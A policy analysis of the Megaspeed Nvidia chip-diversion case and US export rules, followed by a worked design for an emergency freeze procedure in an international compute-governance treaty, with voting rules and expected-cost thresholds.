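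| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Megaspeed starts buying Nvidia chips |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singaporean officers check its premises and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's chief lawyer contacts the agents on the case |
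| October 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton asks Commerce to investigate the alleged diversion |
| Late 2025 | Commerce pauses its inquiry at the request of the Justice Department |
| Early 2026 | Indonesian police search the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary in Jakarta |
| 8 November 2026 | Nvidia's board opens an inquiry into its own chief executive's relationship with Alice Huang |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce files the rule that puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

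The dates for 2024 and for May and June 2025 come from a joint statement that the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published on 16 November. The 18 months run from the request for Nvidia's records to the listing, but the whole case took about two years or more from the start of the investigation. Commerce had opened its inquiry the year before Cotton asked for one, which suggests that even senators could learn little about it.

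The two departments wrote that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June visit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, summarises a more troubling account from the New York Times. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, wrote to the agents that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official above them, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules. Some officials still feared that the contact had tainted the case. According to the Times passages in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), the case went to the Justice Department to protect it from such doubts. The departments presented their joint statement as a correction of inaccurate reports, but it left out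 both the emails and the pause in Commerce's investigation.

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Treasury, War, State and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Senator Pete Ricketts complained that Commerce owed Congress an explanation for the delay.

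If Bessent's account is right, the supporters may have had enough votes. State and War, which the regulations still call Defense, have permanent seats on the committee, and Treasury can join, which would give them three of five votes. Members vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. But these steps begin only when Commerce, as chair, circulates the proposal, so a chair that prefers to wait may be able to delay a majority for months, much as the IAEA Board's leading members held back the referral of Iran.

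A criminal inquiry can be a good reason to delay a public listing, which may lead suspects to hide evidence. That reason is weaker here because agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025 and the company knew it was under suspicion. Waiting became more politically damaging in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of having worked for Chinese intelligence. China called the spying claims "groundless". Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned to the post on 23 November, the day of the listing.

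Nvidia's decision to put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list did more to stop sales than any government measure in the first 18 months. Nvidia made it within weeks of the request for records, faster than any of the councils and committees so far. But the decision was private, so it could not bind other suppliers. No public rule set conditions for it, and nobody outside the company could review it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, notes that listed firms also have trouble getting spare parts and updates for equipment they already use. Licence applications face a presumption of denial. The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

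Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say that a diversion had occurred or which chips might have reached unauthorised users. Megaspeed says it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights. The Justice Department had not announced charges against Megaspeed when the listing appeared.

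A finding of risk is a reasonable basis for a short halt while nobody knows where the chips are. It is harder to defend as the basis for an open-ended measure imposed after two years of investigation. By then, Commerce either had evidence it could summarise for the companies or had reason to doubt its suspicion. A temporary denial order in 2025 would have required BIS to justify the order every 180 days, but it would also have required evidence of an imminent violation.

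### Three days over five countries

While the listing was still pending, the US government imposed a much broader measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public can comment on it. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, filed it on 16 November and brought it into force on 19 November. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

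The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also requires a licence for exports to any country if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

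Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for the second requirement as 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H100 chips, at a little under 16,000 units each, whether they are in one data centre or in several that work as one.

BIS gave data centres that already serve such customers above the limit 90 days to obtain a licence, and allowed a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. Companies with American headquarters need no licence to receive chips in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian one.

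BIS moved less quickly than its three days' notice suggests. News reports had described a draft rule on Malaysia and Thailand as early as July 2025, so officials had considered such a measure for more than a year. The rule also came within days of the reports on Nvidia and Megaspeed. It avoided a dispute over the facts of a particular case, because BIS had to judge only that some countries were riskier than others, whereas a listing needs specific facts about each company.

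In an unusual line in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Although Commerce could delay a listing, it did not delay this rule, which the White House wanted.

Adding another country takes even fewer people. The commerce secretary can do it without a vote, after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule sets no end date, and despite its name, an interim rule does not lapse. BIS issued its first broad restrictions on AI chips as an interim final rule in October 2022, and amended versions of them still apply. The five countries have no equivalent of the WHO's three-month limit or the IMF's one-year limit, after which somebody must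 decide again.

### What the importing states saw and did

US agents have no police powers in Southeast Asia, so they depended on local authorities to find out what had happened to the chips. Singaporean officers took part in the visit to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore also opened its own investigation, which was still under way when the listing appeared.

The clearest physical evidence came from Indonesia. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reports that police searched the Jakarta office in early 2026 after the FBI asked for help tracing the chips. A senior Indonesian official said that they found server racks but no processors. The racks seemed never to have been unpacked, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. The official also said investigators believe that much of the hardware Megaspeed bought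 went to Indonesia and then to China. This remains an allegation, since the official spoke anonymously and the police declined to comment, and the absence of chips from one office does not show where they are.

The extent of the FBI's role in the search is unclear. Soeriaatmadja's source described an Indonesian search at the FBI's request, while the headline of Yunizar (2026), *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia*, presents it as a joint operation. The difference matters to governments sensitive about foreign agents on their territory.

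Malaysia could contribute its trade records, which are among the few sources that can show a shipment leaving the country again. US officials cannot inspect these records on their own authority. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced AI chips of US origin. On 13 November 2026 its trade ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done so legally.

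The governments responded to the new rule with more caution than protest:

- Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said that it was discussing the details with US authorities and affected companies. After the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the country did not want companies to use it as a conduit for evading US controls.
- Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that her country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely.
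- Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment.
- Malaysia had already promised, before the rule, to work with Singapore and the United States against smuggling.

Brazil stands out in the group because the companies in the Megaspeed listing are all in Southeast Asia. In its summary, BIS described the risk in the same way for all five countries.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Singapore's government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions but can act when someone breaks Singaporean law. It did so in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the final users of servers. Singapore therefore acts against violations of US export law only when the same conduct breaks its own law or when its government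 chooses to help.

### The case for acting alone

The strongest argument for leaving the decision to one government is that this government controls what buyers need. A US licence requirement binds Nvidia on the first day, without a treaty or a vote abroad. Advance notice would also have helped buyers evade the rule, because they could have imported chips during the two-month comment period. Evidence on smuggling often comes from intelligence services or criminal investigations, and US officials are reluctant to share it with a large group of states. BIS added in its press release that the existing limits on shipments to China would mean little if Chinese companies could use the same chips remotely in third countries.

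These arguments explain the interim rule better than the Megaspeed case. For most of the 18 months, no foreign government obstructed action. The delay arose within one administration, from a disputed contact with Nvidia, a transfer between departments and, according to Bessent, Commerce's reluctance. An international council might have been even slower. But giving one government the power did not remove the problem of decision-makers who prefer to wait, and it left foreign governments with no way to formally raise the alarm or to ask why nothing had happened.

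Importing states bear much of the burden. In Indonesia, a local joint venture called Raia Grid planned to start assembling its first 140 to 150 Nvidia processors in December 2026, and an Australian and a Singaporean company were planning a 360-megawatt Nvidia campus on the island of Batam. Neither project appears to qualify for the exemption for American firms. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre operator Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was "still an interim rule". That uncertainty also burdens companies that have to order chips and electricity years ahead.

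American policy has also changed often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and set limits for most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until the interim rule of November 2026. Foreign governments could send comments each time, but had no right to an answer and no vote.

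The new rule may also weaken the cooperation on which enforcement depends. Singapore helped with the inspection and Indonesia with the search, yet both are among the five countries. A government that finds diverted chips supplies evidence that its country is a risky destination, so it may prefer not to look hard. BIS tries to counter this by warning that it will consider import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and listings of companies for countries that tolerate evasion. The Thai response suggests that such pressure can work, at least on a government that wants to keep buying chips. But this pressure does not reward a government for reporting a smuggler early, and there is no stated test for lifting the licence requirement once a country has improved its controls.

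## An emergency procedure for an international compute regime

Several groups have drafted treaties for a compute regime, an international arrangement that governs who may buy, hold and use advanced AI chips. The groups mainly want to stop dangerous AI development, and they are concerned about chip diversion mostly because it offers a way around the treaties' limits.

### Emergency powers in published drafts

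The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out a treaty that would ban large training runs. Members would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities.

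The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, decides by consensus. It appoints a Director-General, who heads a technical body. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the size of permitted training runs, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, which initially requires both governments to agree.

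This emergency power applies only to rules. If a cloud company in Malaysia passed chips to a forbidden user, the Director-General could tighten the limits for everyone but could not use this power to stop the company's next delivery. Under the ordinary rules, members must announce each transfer of chips 14 days ahead, and the technical body must approve it. Staff could therefore hold up a suspicious delivery, although transfers between members have a presumption of approval. The draft sets no deadline for such a delay, or for an order pausing a training run. The 30-day limit on emergency rule changes therefore does not protect a single company from a long halt.

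Both council members must also agree to each challenge inspection, so either can shield itself or an ally. Once they agree, the inspected state must give access within 24 hours. Under the chemical weapons treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

Importing states have little say. The council may invite chosen members to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote, and there is no plenary. Importing states do not pay into the regular budget, so they cannot gain leverage by withholding contributions. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two powers. Scher and colleagues argue that having fewer decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive. That holds when the two powers agree, but because they are rivals,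 the council can deadlock as easily as the Security Council.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a plenary that meets at least once a year and a council of 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected for two years. No member has a veto. The Director-General has the same 30-day power, after which the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes.

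A simple majority of those present and voting confirms the change, so six votes are enough at the minimum attendance of ten. Challenge inspections also need a simple majority. The council needs a two-thirds majority only to appoint or recall the Director-General and, under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, to exempt activities such as medical technology from the training limits.

Importing states would gain a vote in the plenary and a chance at a council seat. They could also demand an explanation from another member within five days, and *Article XI*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that the council could take its recommendations to the UN. But the five permanent seats do not match the chip trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) places the key chip companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and of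 these only the United States is a permanent member.

Belfield's own proposal, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that it complied with agreed safeguards. A state that came back into compliance could ask for a new assessment. This gives importing states a published condition for access, which the American rule on five countries lacks. But certification applies to whole countries, so it is a poorly targeted response to one dishonest buyer.

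| Draft | Who decides | Main power | What an importing state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, by consensus | Director-General changes limits for 30 days | Debate by invitation |
| If Anyone Builds It | Plenary, and a council of 15 | The same | A plenary vote and a chance at a council seat |
| Belfield | Members, relying on an agency's findings | Members withhold chips from states that fail the safeguards | A known condition for access and a way back |

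Other proposals also apply their fast powers to AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting regulators revise computing limits quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement tools in eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

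### A worked procedure

The following procedure is an illustration, not a proposal by any government. It assumes a treaty with 60 parties, ten of them supplier states and 50 importing states. The suppliers elect five of the council's 15 members from among themselves, and the importing states elect the other ten. Taiwan would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

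1. Any party can report a suspicion, and the secretariat can also act on its own findings. The treaty lists the triggers: chips that fail a location check, chips missing from the site where they should be, records of an unauthorised re-export, or specific evidence of a planned diversion.
2. On day 0 the head of the secretariat freezes deliveries to a named buyer and to companies under the same control. All supplier states must stop shipments. Chips that the buyer already has keep running, because switching them off would also hurt its customers.
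3. Within 24 hours the importing state receives the evidence. It must admit a joint inspection team within another 24 hours. The buyer receives a summary of the reasons by day 3.
4. Until day 7 the council can lift the freeze with ten of its 15 votes.
5. On day 7 the freeze lapses unless the council has confirmed it by a majority in each group. A confirmed freeze can last until day 90, and the vote also calls a special session of the plenary.
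6. On day 90 the freeze lapses unless 40 of the 60 parties have voted to extend it. It ends at the latest one year after day 0.
7. A longer ban requires a formal finding that the buyer diverted chips, after a hearing. Nobody can start a new freeze on the same facts.
8. If the freeze ends without such a finding, a fund pays the buyer's documented losses.

If the head of the secretariat rejects a party's request or does not answer within three days, the party can ask the council to impose the freeze under the voting rule in step 5. This guards against an official who is reluctant to act, as the WHO's Director-General was during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The secretariat can also act on its own findings, because states are reluctant to accuse each other. That reluctance has left the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections unused.

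The special session is modeled on the one in the nuclear test ban treaty. In the text published by Justice Canada, the treaty's council can request a special session of the plenary, and so can any party with the support of a majority. In the compute regime, that majority would be 31 parties, so states outside the council could also bring a freeze before the plenary early.

All the majorities count absent members, which gives the following blocking minorities:

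| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest blocking minority | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the freeze before day 7 | 10 of 15 | 6 members | Those who want the freeze |
| Confirm it until day 90 | 3 of 5 suppliers and 6 of 10 importing states | 3 suppliers or 5 importing states | The buyer |
| Extend it for up to a year | 40 of 60 | 21 parties | The buyer |

During the first week, a freeze stays in place unless members vote to lift it, so undecided governments help to sustain it. The importing members can lift it without a supplier's vote only if all ten agree. From day 7, the freeze continues only if its supporters find enough votes to confirm it. Nine votes can be enough if they come from three suppliers and six importing states, but 12 are not enough if three suppliers withhold their support. No single state has a veto. In the plenary, the ten suppliers need at least 30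 importing states to vote with them to extend a freeze, and at least 11 to block an extension.

A council member that hosts the buyer can speak on confirmation but not vote. The importing group then has nine voters and needs five votes in favour, so it still takes five to block.

The Shapley–Shubik index, applied earlier to the Security Council, gives a rough measure of influence over confirmation. A supplier is decisive if exactly two other suppliers and at least six importing states already support confirmation. The probability is about 8.5 per cent for each supplier, or 43 per cent for the five together. The ten importing states hold the other 57 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for the ten elected members of the Security Council.

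### What the importing state sees

The importing state has the customs records and police powers that can settle the case, so it needs more than the buyer's name. The file it receives should contain the serial numbers, the shipping documents, the results of failed checks and a summary of any intelligence. Supplier states will often refuse to release the underlying intelligence, but an independent examiner with security clearance, similar to the Ombudsperson for the UN's terrorism list, could read it and tell the council whether the summary is fair.

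The host government can establish some disputed facts more easily than anyone else. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean chip buyer, denies that its founder still has a role there, while Singapore's authorities say that she downplayed her role. A government can check such claims against company records, bank mandates and interviews.

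The buyer should also be able to clear itself quickly. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). That was 17 months after US and Singaporean officers visited its premises. Under the procedure, an honest buyer would have a reason to start the census on day 1, and the joint team could check a sample of the serial numbers.

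### Why proof should rise with duration

Let p be the probability that the buyer will divert the chips, C the cost of a wrongful freeze and L the loss from diversion. A freeze has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it does harm only if the buyer is honest. Letting the delivery go ahead has an expected cost of p × L. The freeze is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

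p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a buyer is waiting for 2,000 chips worth $35,000 each, or $70 million in total, and would rent them out at $2 an hour each. A week's delay costs 2,000 × $2 × 168 hours, or $672,000, so the threshold is 0.672 / 70.672, or about 1 per cent. A 90-day freeze costs $8.64 million and raises the threshold to 11 per cent, and a one-year freeze costs $35 million and raises it to 33 per cent. If the freeze lasted for the chips' whole working life of four years, the lost rent would reach $140 million and the threshold 67 per cent.

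The harm from a wrongful freeze grows every day while the value of the chips stays the same, so a longer freeze needs stronger proof. A treaty can state the standard of proof in words, such as "specific grounds for suspicion" for the first week and "more likely than not" for an indefinite ban. It should not rely on larger majorities alone, because votes also reflect alliances.

The threshold depends on the rent lost per chip relative to the chip's price, and not on the number of chips, because C and L both grow in proportion to that number. Three sources imply a price of about $30,000 to $34,000 per chip. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, cites customs data showing that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, or roughly $34,000 each. Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 H100s works out at about $31,000 each. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates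 illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

The rent of $2 an hour is an assumption. It would earn $17,520 a year per chip, enough to recover the price in two years before electricity and other costs, which is plausible for equipment that soon becomes outdated. Rents differ by chip and contract, however, and newer chips can cost much more to hire. The table shows how the thresholds respond to different assumptions:

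| Assumption | 7 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.0% | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Price of $30,000 per chip | 1.1% | 12.6% | 36.9% |
| Rent of $4 an hour | 1.9% | 19.8% | 50.0% |
| Loss from diversion of ten times the price | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Extra $5 million in damage to the buyer's reputation | 7.5% | 16.3% | 36.4% |

Governments restrict these chips because of what a foreign army or laboratory might do with them, and the harm from diversion could be many times the chips' price. Diverted chips are also hard to recover. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A cluster of 2,000 would probably go undetected.

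Other omissions make a freeze look better than it is. A freeze cannot bring back chips that have already left, so L should include only deliveries still to come. Smugglers may also find another supplier. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, together worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $34,000 per chip, the shipments averaged about eight chips each, far too small to trigger a procedure aimed at large buyers. If half of the frozen chips would reach the same users by another route, the benefit halves and the thresholds rise as much as if the rent had doubled.

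Damage to a buyer's reputation, the last row of the table, has the clearest consequence for the design. It can come on the first day, however long the freeze lasts, so it raises the threshold more for short freezes than for long ones. The secretariat should therefore keep the freeze confidential for the first week as far as it can, although the sellers would know. The importing state can suffer too. CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026) cites analysts who expect the affair to slow things down for firms in Singapore.

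By day 7 the first week's losses cannot be recovered, so the council should weigh only the remaining 83 days. This lowers its threshold from 11 to about 10 per cent. On day 90, the plenary's threshold likewise falls from 33 to 27 per cent.

### From a failed check to a probability

A council can estimate how much a piece of evidence should change its view of p, which it cannot observe directly. As an invented example, suppose that five buyers in 1,000 divert chips, and that a location check fails for 90 per cent of those who divert and 5 per cent of those who do not. The check would flag, on average, 4.5 dishonest buyers and about 50 honest ones, so the probability that a flagged buyer has diverted chips is about 8 per cent.

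This probability is well above the threshold for a one-week freeze but below the threshold for 90 days. The head of the secretariat should freeze deliveries, but the council should not confirm the freeze on this evidence alone. If the buyer also fails the joint team's chip count, and the count has the same error rates as the first test, the probability rises to about 62 per cent, which is enough for a freeze of 90 days or a year. This figure assumes that errors in the two tests are independent. Careless record-keeping could make an honest buyer fail both, and the count would then be weaker evidence.

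If each of the 1,000 buyers in the example is waiting for 2,000 chips, compensation for the wrongful freezes in the first week would cost about $33 million. About 2.5 honest buyers would fail the count, and freezing their deliveries until day 90 would cost another $20 million. A levy of $27 per chip, less than 0.1 per cent of the price, would cover both. Without confirmation by a count, all 50 honest buyers with frozen orders might lose 90 days of deliveries, at a cost of about $430 million.

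### Megaspeed on this timetable

The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. The table compares the procedure with what happened, taking 15 May as day 0 because the exact date of the request is not public.

| Day | Date | Under the procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 May 2025 | The head of the secretariat freezes deliveries | Commerce asks for Nvidia's records during the month |
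| 7 | 22 May 2025 | The council confirms the freeze or it lapses | No public measure; officers visit the premises in June, when Nvidia also stops sales |
| 90 | 13 August 2025 | The plenary extends the freeze or it lapses | Nvidia's lawyer contacts the agents during the month |
| 365 | 15 May 2026 | The freeze ends; a ban needs a formal finding | The Justice Department's criminal inquiry continues |
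| 557 | 23 November 2026 | – | Commerce files the Entity List rule |

Under the procedure, the council would have had to decide 550 days before the listing and the plenary 467 days before it. On the dates of the actual case, the council would have voted before the officers visited, so the procedure needs to provide for access within days.

The evidence might not have been enough for 90 days. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton's office summarised a press report that US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, and that Megaspeed's offices were nearly empty. Unopened boxes are suspicious in a business that earns money by renting out chips, but they also show that the chips had not left Malaysia. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's claim that reviews by US officials,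 Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no violations. A council with this evidence could reasonably have let the freeze lapse, and Megaspeed could then have tried to buy again.

In that case the public procedure would have been weaker than Nvidia's private decision to stop selling, which needed no vote. Nvidia's decision may not have been what ended the purchases, since the senator's letter suggests that Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began to act against smuggling. The police search in Jakarta in early 2026 would have been a new fact and could have started a new freeze.

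Acting earlier would have brought a larger gain. The Commerce investigation began in late 2024, according to the New York Times account that China Money Network cites. Thairath Online reports that more than half of Megaspeed's chips, or more than 68,000, belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia began shipping those in large numbers only around the end of 2024, so most of Megaspeed's chips probably arrived after US officials had become suspicious. A freeze that winter could have covered far more of them than one in May, but the United States would have had to share its suspicion with an international official within weeks.

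More serious evidence appeared five days after the listing. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. The report does not by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed. If they did, freezing new deliveries after the chips had left Megaspeed would not have brought them back.

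The case also shows why a freeze has to cover related companies, since a freeze on one company name would have left the others free to order. According to Bot Mutiny, the US rule lists "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies. C4ADS describes a network of owners behind the group, some of whom may have ties to China.

### Suppliers may still act alone

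The United States could impose its own ban on day 1 of any freeze, and no realistic treaty would prevent that. As a supplier with that power, it has little reason to wait for ten importing states.

The procedure would have to offer supplier states something they cannot get alone. A freeze would bind all of them at once, and a joint team would have a right of access within 24 hours, whereas US agents now depend on the goodwill of the local police. In exchange, importing states could ask for faster deliveries. The American rule reserves an exemption for US companies, and a treaty could extend it to companies from every party that admits inspectors.

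If the council let a freeze lapse and a supplier then imposed a national ban, the treaty could require the supplier to explain its reasons to the plenary. Debates after vetoes at the UN suggest that this would rarely change the supplier's decision. Importing states would benefit mainly from the cases that a supplier is willing to bring, because they would see the evidence and have a vote. The procedure would be of little use if the largest supplier stayed outside the treaty.

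### Leaks and stalling

A government could warn a buyer that an investigation is under way. The order of steps limits this risk, because deliveries stop before the council and the importing state learn of the case. If each government had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 14 per cent in a council of 15 and 45 per cent in a plenary of 60. The plenary should therefore decide on the basis of a summary, and only the examiner and a few secretariat staff should see the sources.

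Even with secrecy before the freeze, a buyer could move the chips it already has as soon as it learns of the case, so the joint team needs quick access. A host government that delays the team for more than 24 hours should expect the council to treat the delay as evidence.

Stalling is harder to prevent. Five importing members can end a freeze on day 7 by staying away, and a country that sells data centre services to Chinese firms may have good commercial reasons to do so. If the council counted only votes cast, absence would no longer end a freeze, but a few members could then confirm one that most importing states had never examined. Counting all members is safer for importing states, but a supplier that loses several votes through absence will go back to national measures, over which importing states have no control.

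### False alarms and capture

In the example above, about 11 of every 12 freezes in the first week would hit an honest buyer because the threshold is low, even if every official acted in good faith. Importing states would have to accept this error rate in advance, and they are more likely to do so if each mistaken freeze is short, confidential and compensated. A limit on the number of freezes per buyer and year would stop a hostile government from imposing one-week freezes back to back on slightly different facts. Scher and colleagues similarly limit challenge inspections to 20 a year on any one member's territory.

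Compensation can also distort decisions. A head of the secretariat who has to defend each payment may become too cautious, so the fund should publish totals rather than individual awards. It should cover only documented losses, so that a buyer cannot profit from provoking a freeze. A government that knowingly supplied false evidence should reimburse the fund.

Either a government or the chip sellers could capture the procedure. The secretariat would depend heavily on American intelligence, as the IAEA often has. Customs data from importing states and the register of chip locations would give it a second source. Sellers could also provide information, but they have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia described the claims about Megaspeed as "thoroughly investigated and debunked" before its chief executive admitted a relationship with Megaspeed's founder.

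The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, also needs some independence from the council. MIRI's draft allows a second four-year term and lets the council recall the Director-General, which gives two governments strong influence over the person who has to act against their companies. A single longer term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would be safer. Funding the secretariat with a levy on chip sales would reduce its dependence on voluntary contributions, although a supplier could still refuse to collect the levy.

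The vote by groups protects importing states from the suppliers, but it does not protect a single importing state from all the others. Three suppliers and six importing members, all competing with the host country for data centre investment, could confirm a 90-day freeze on the host's largest company. The host could see and answer the evidence and bring in the independent examiner. Its company could claim compensation afterwards, but would not get back the customers it lost to competitors during the freeze.
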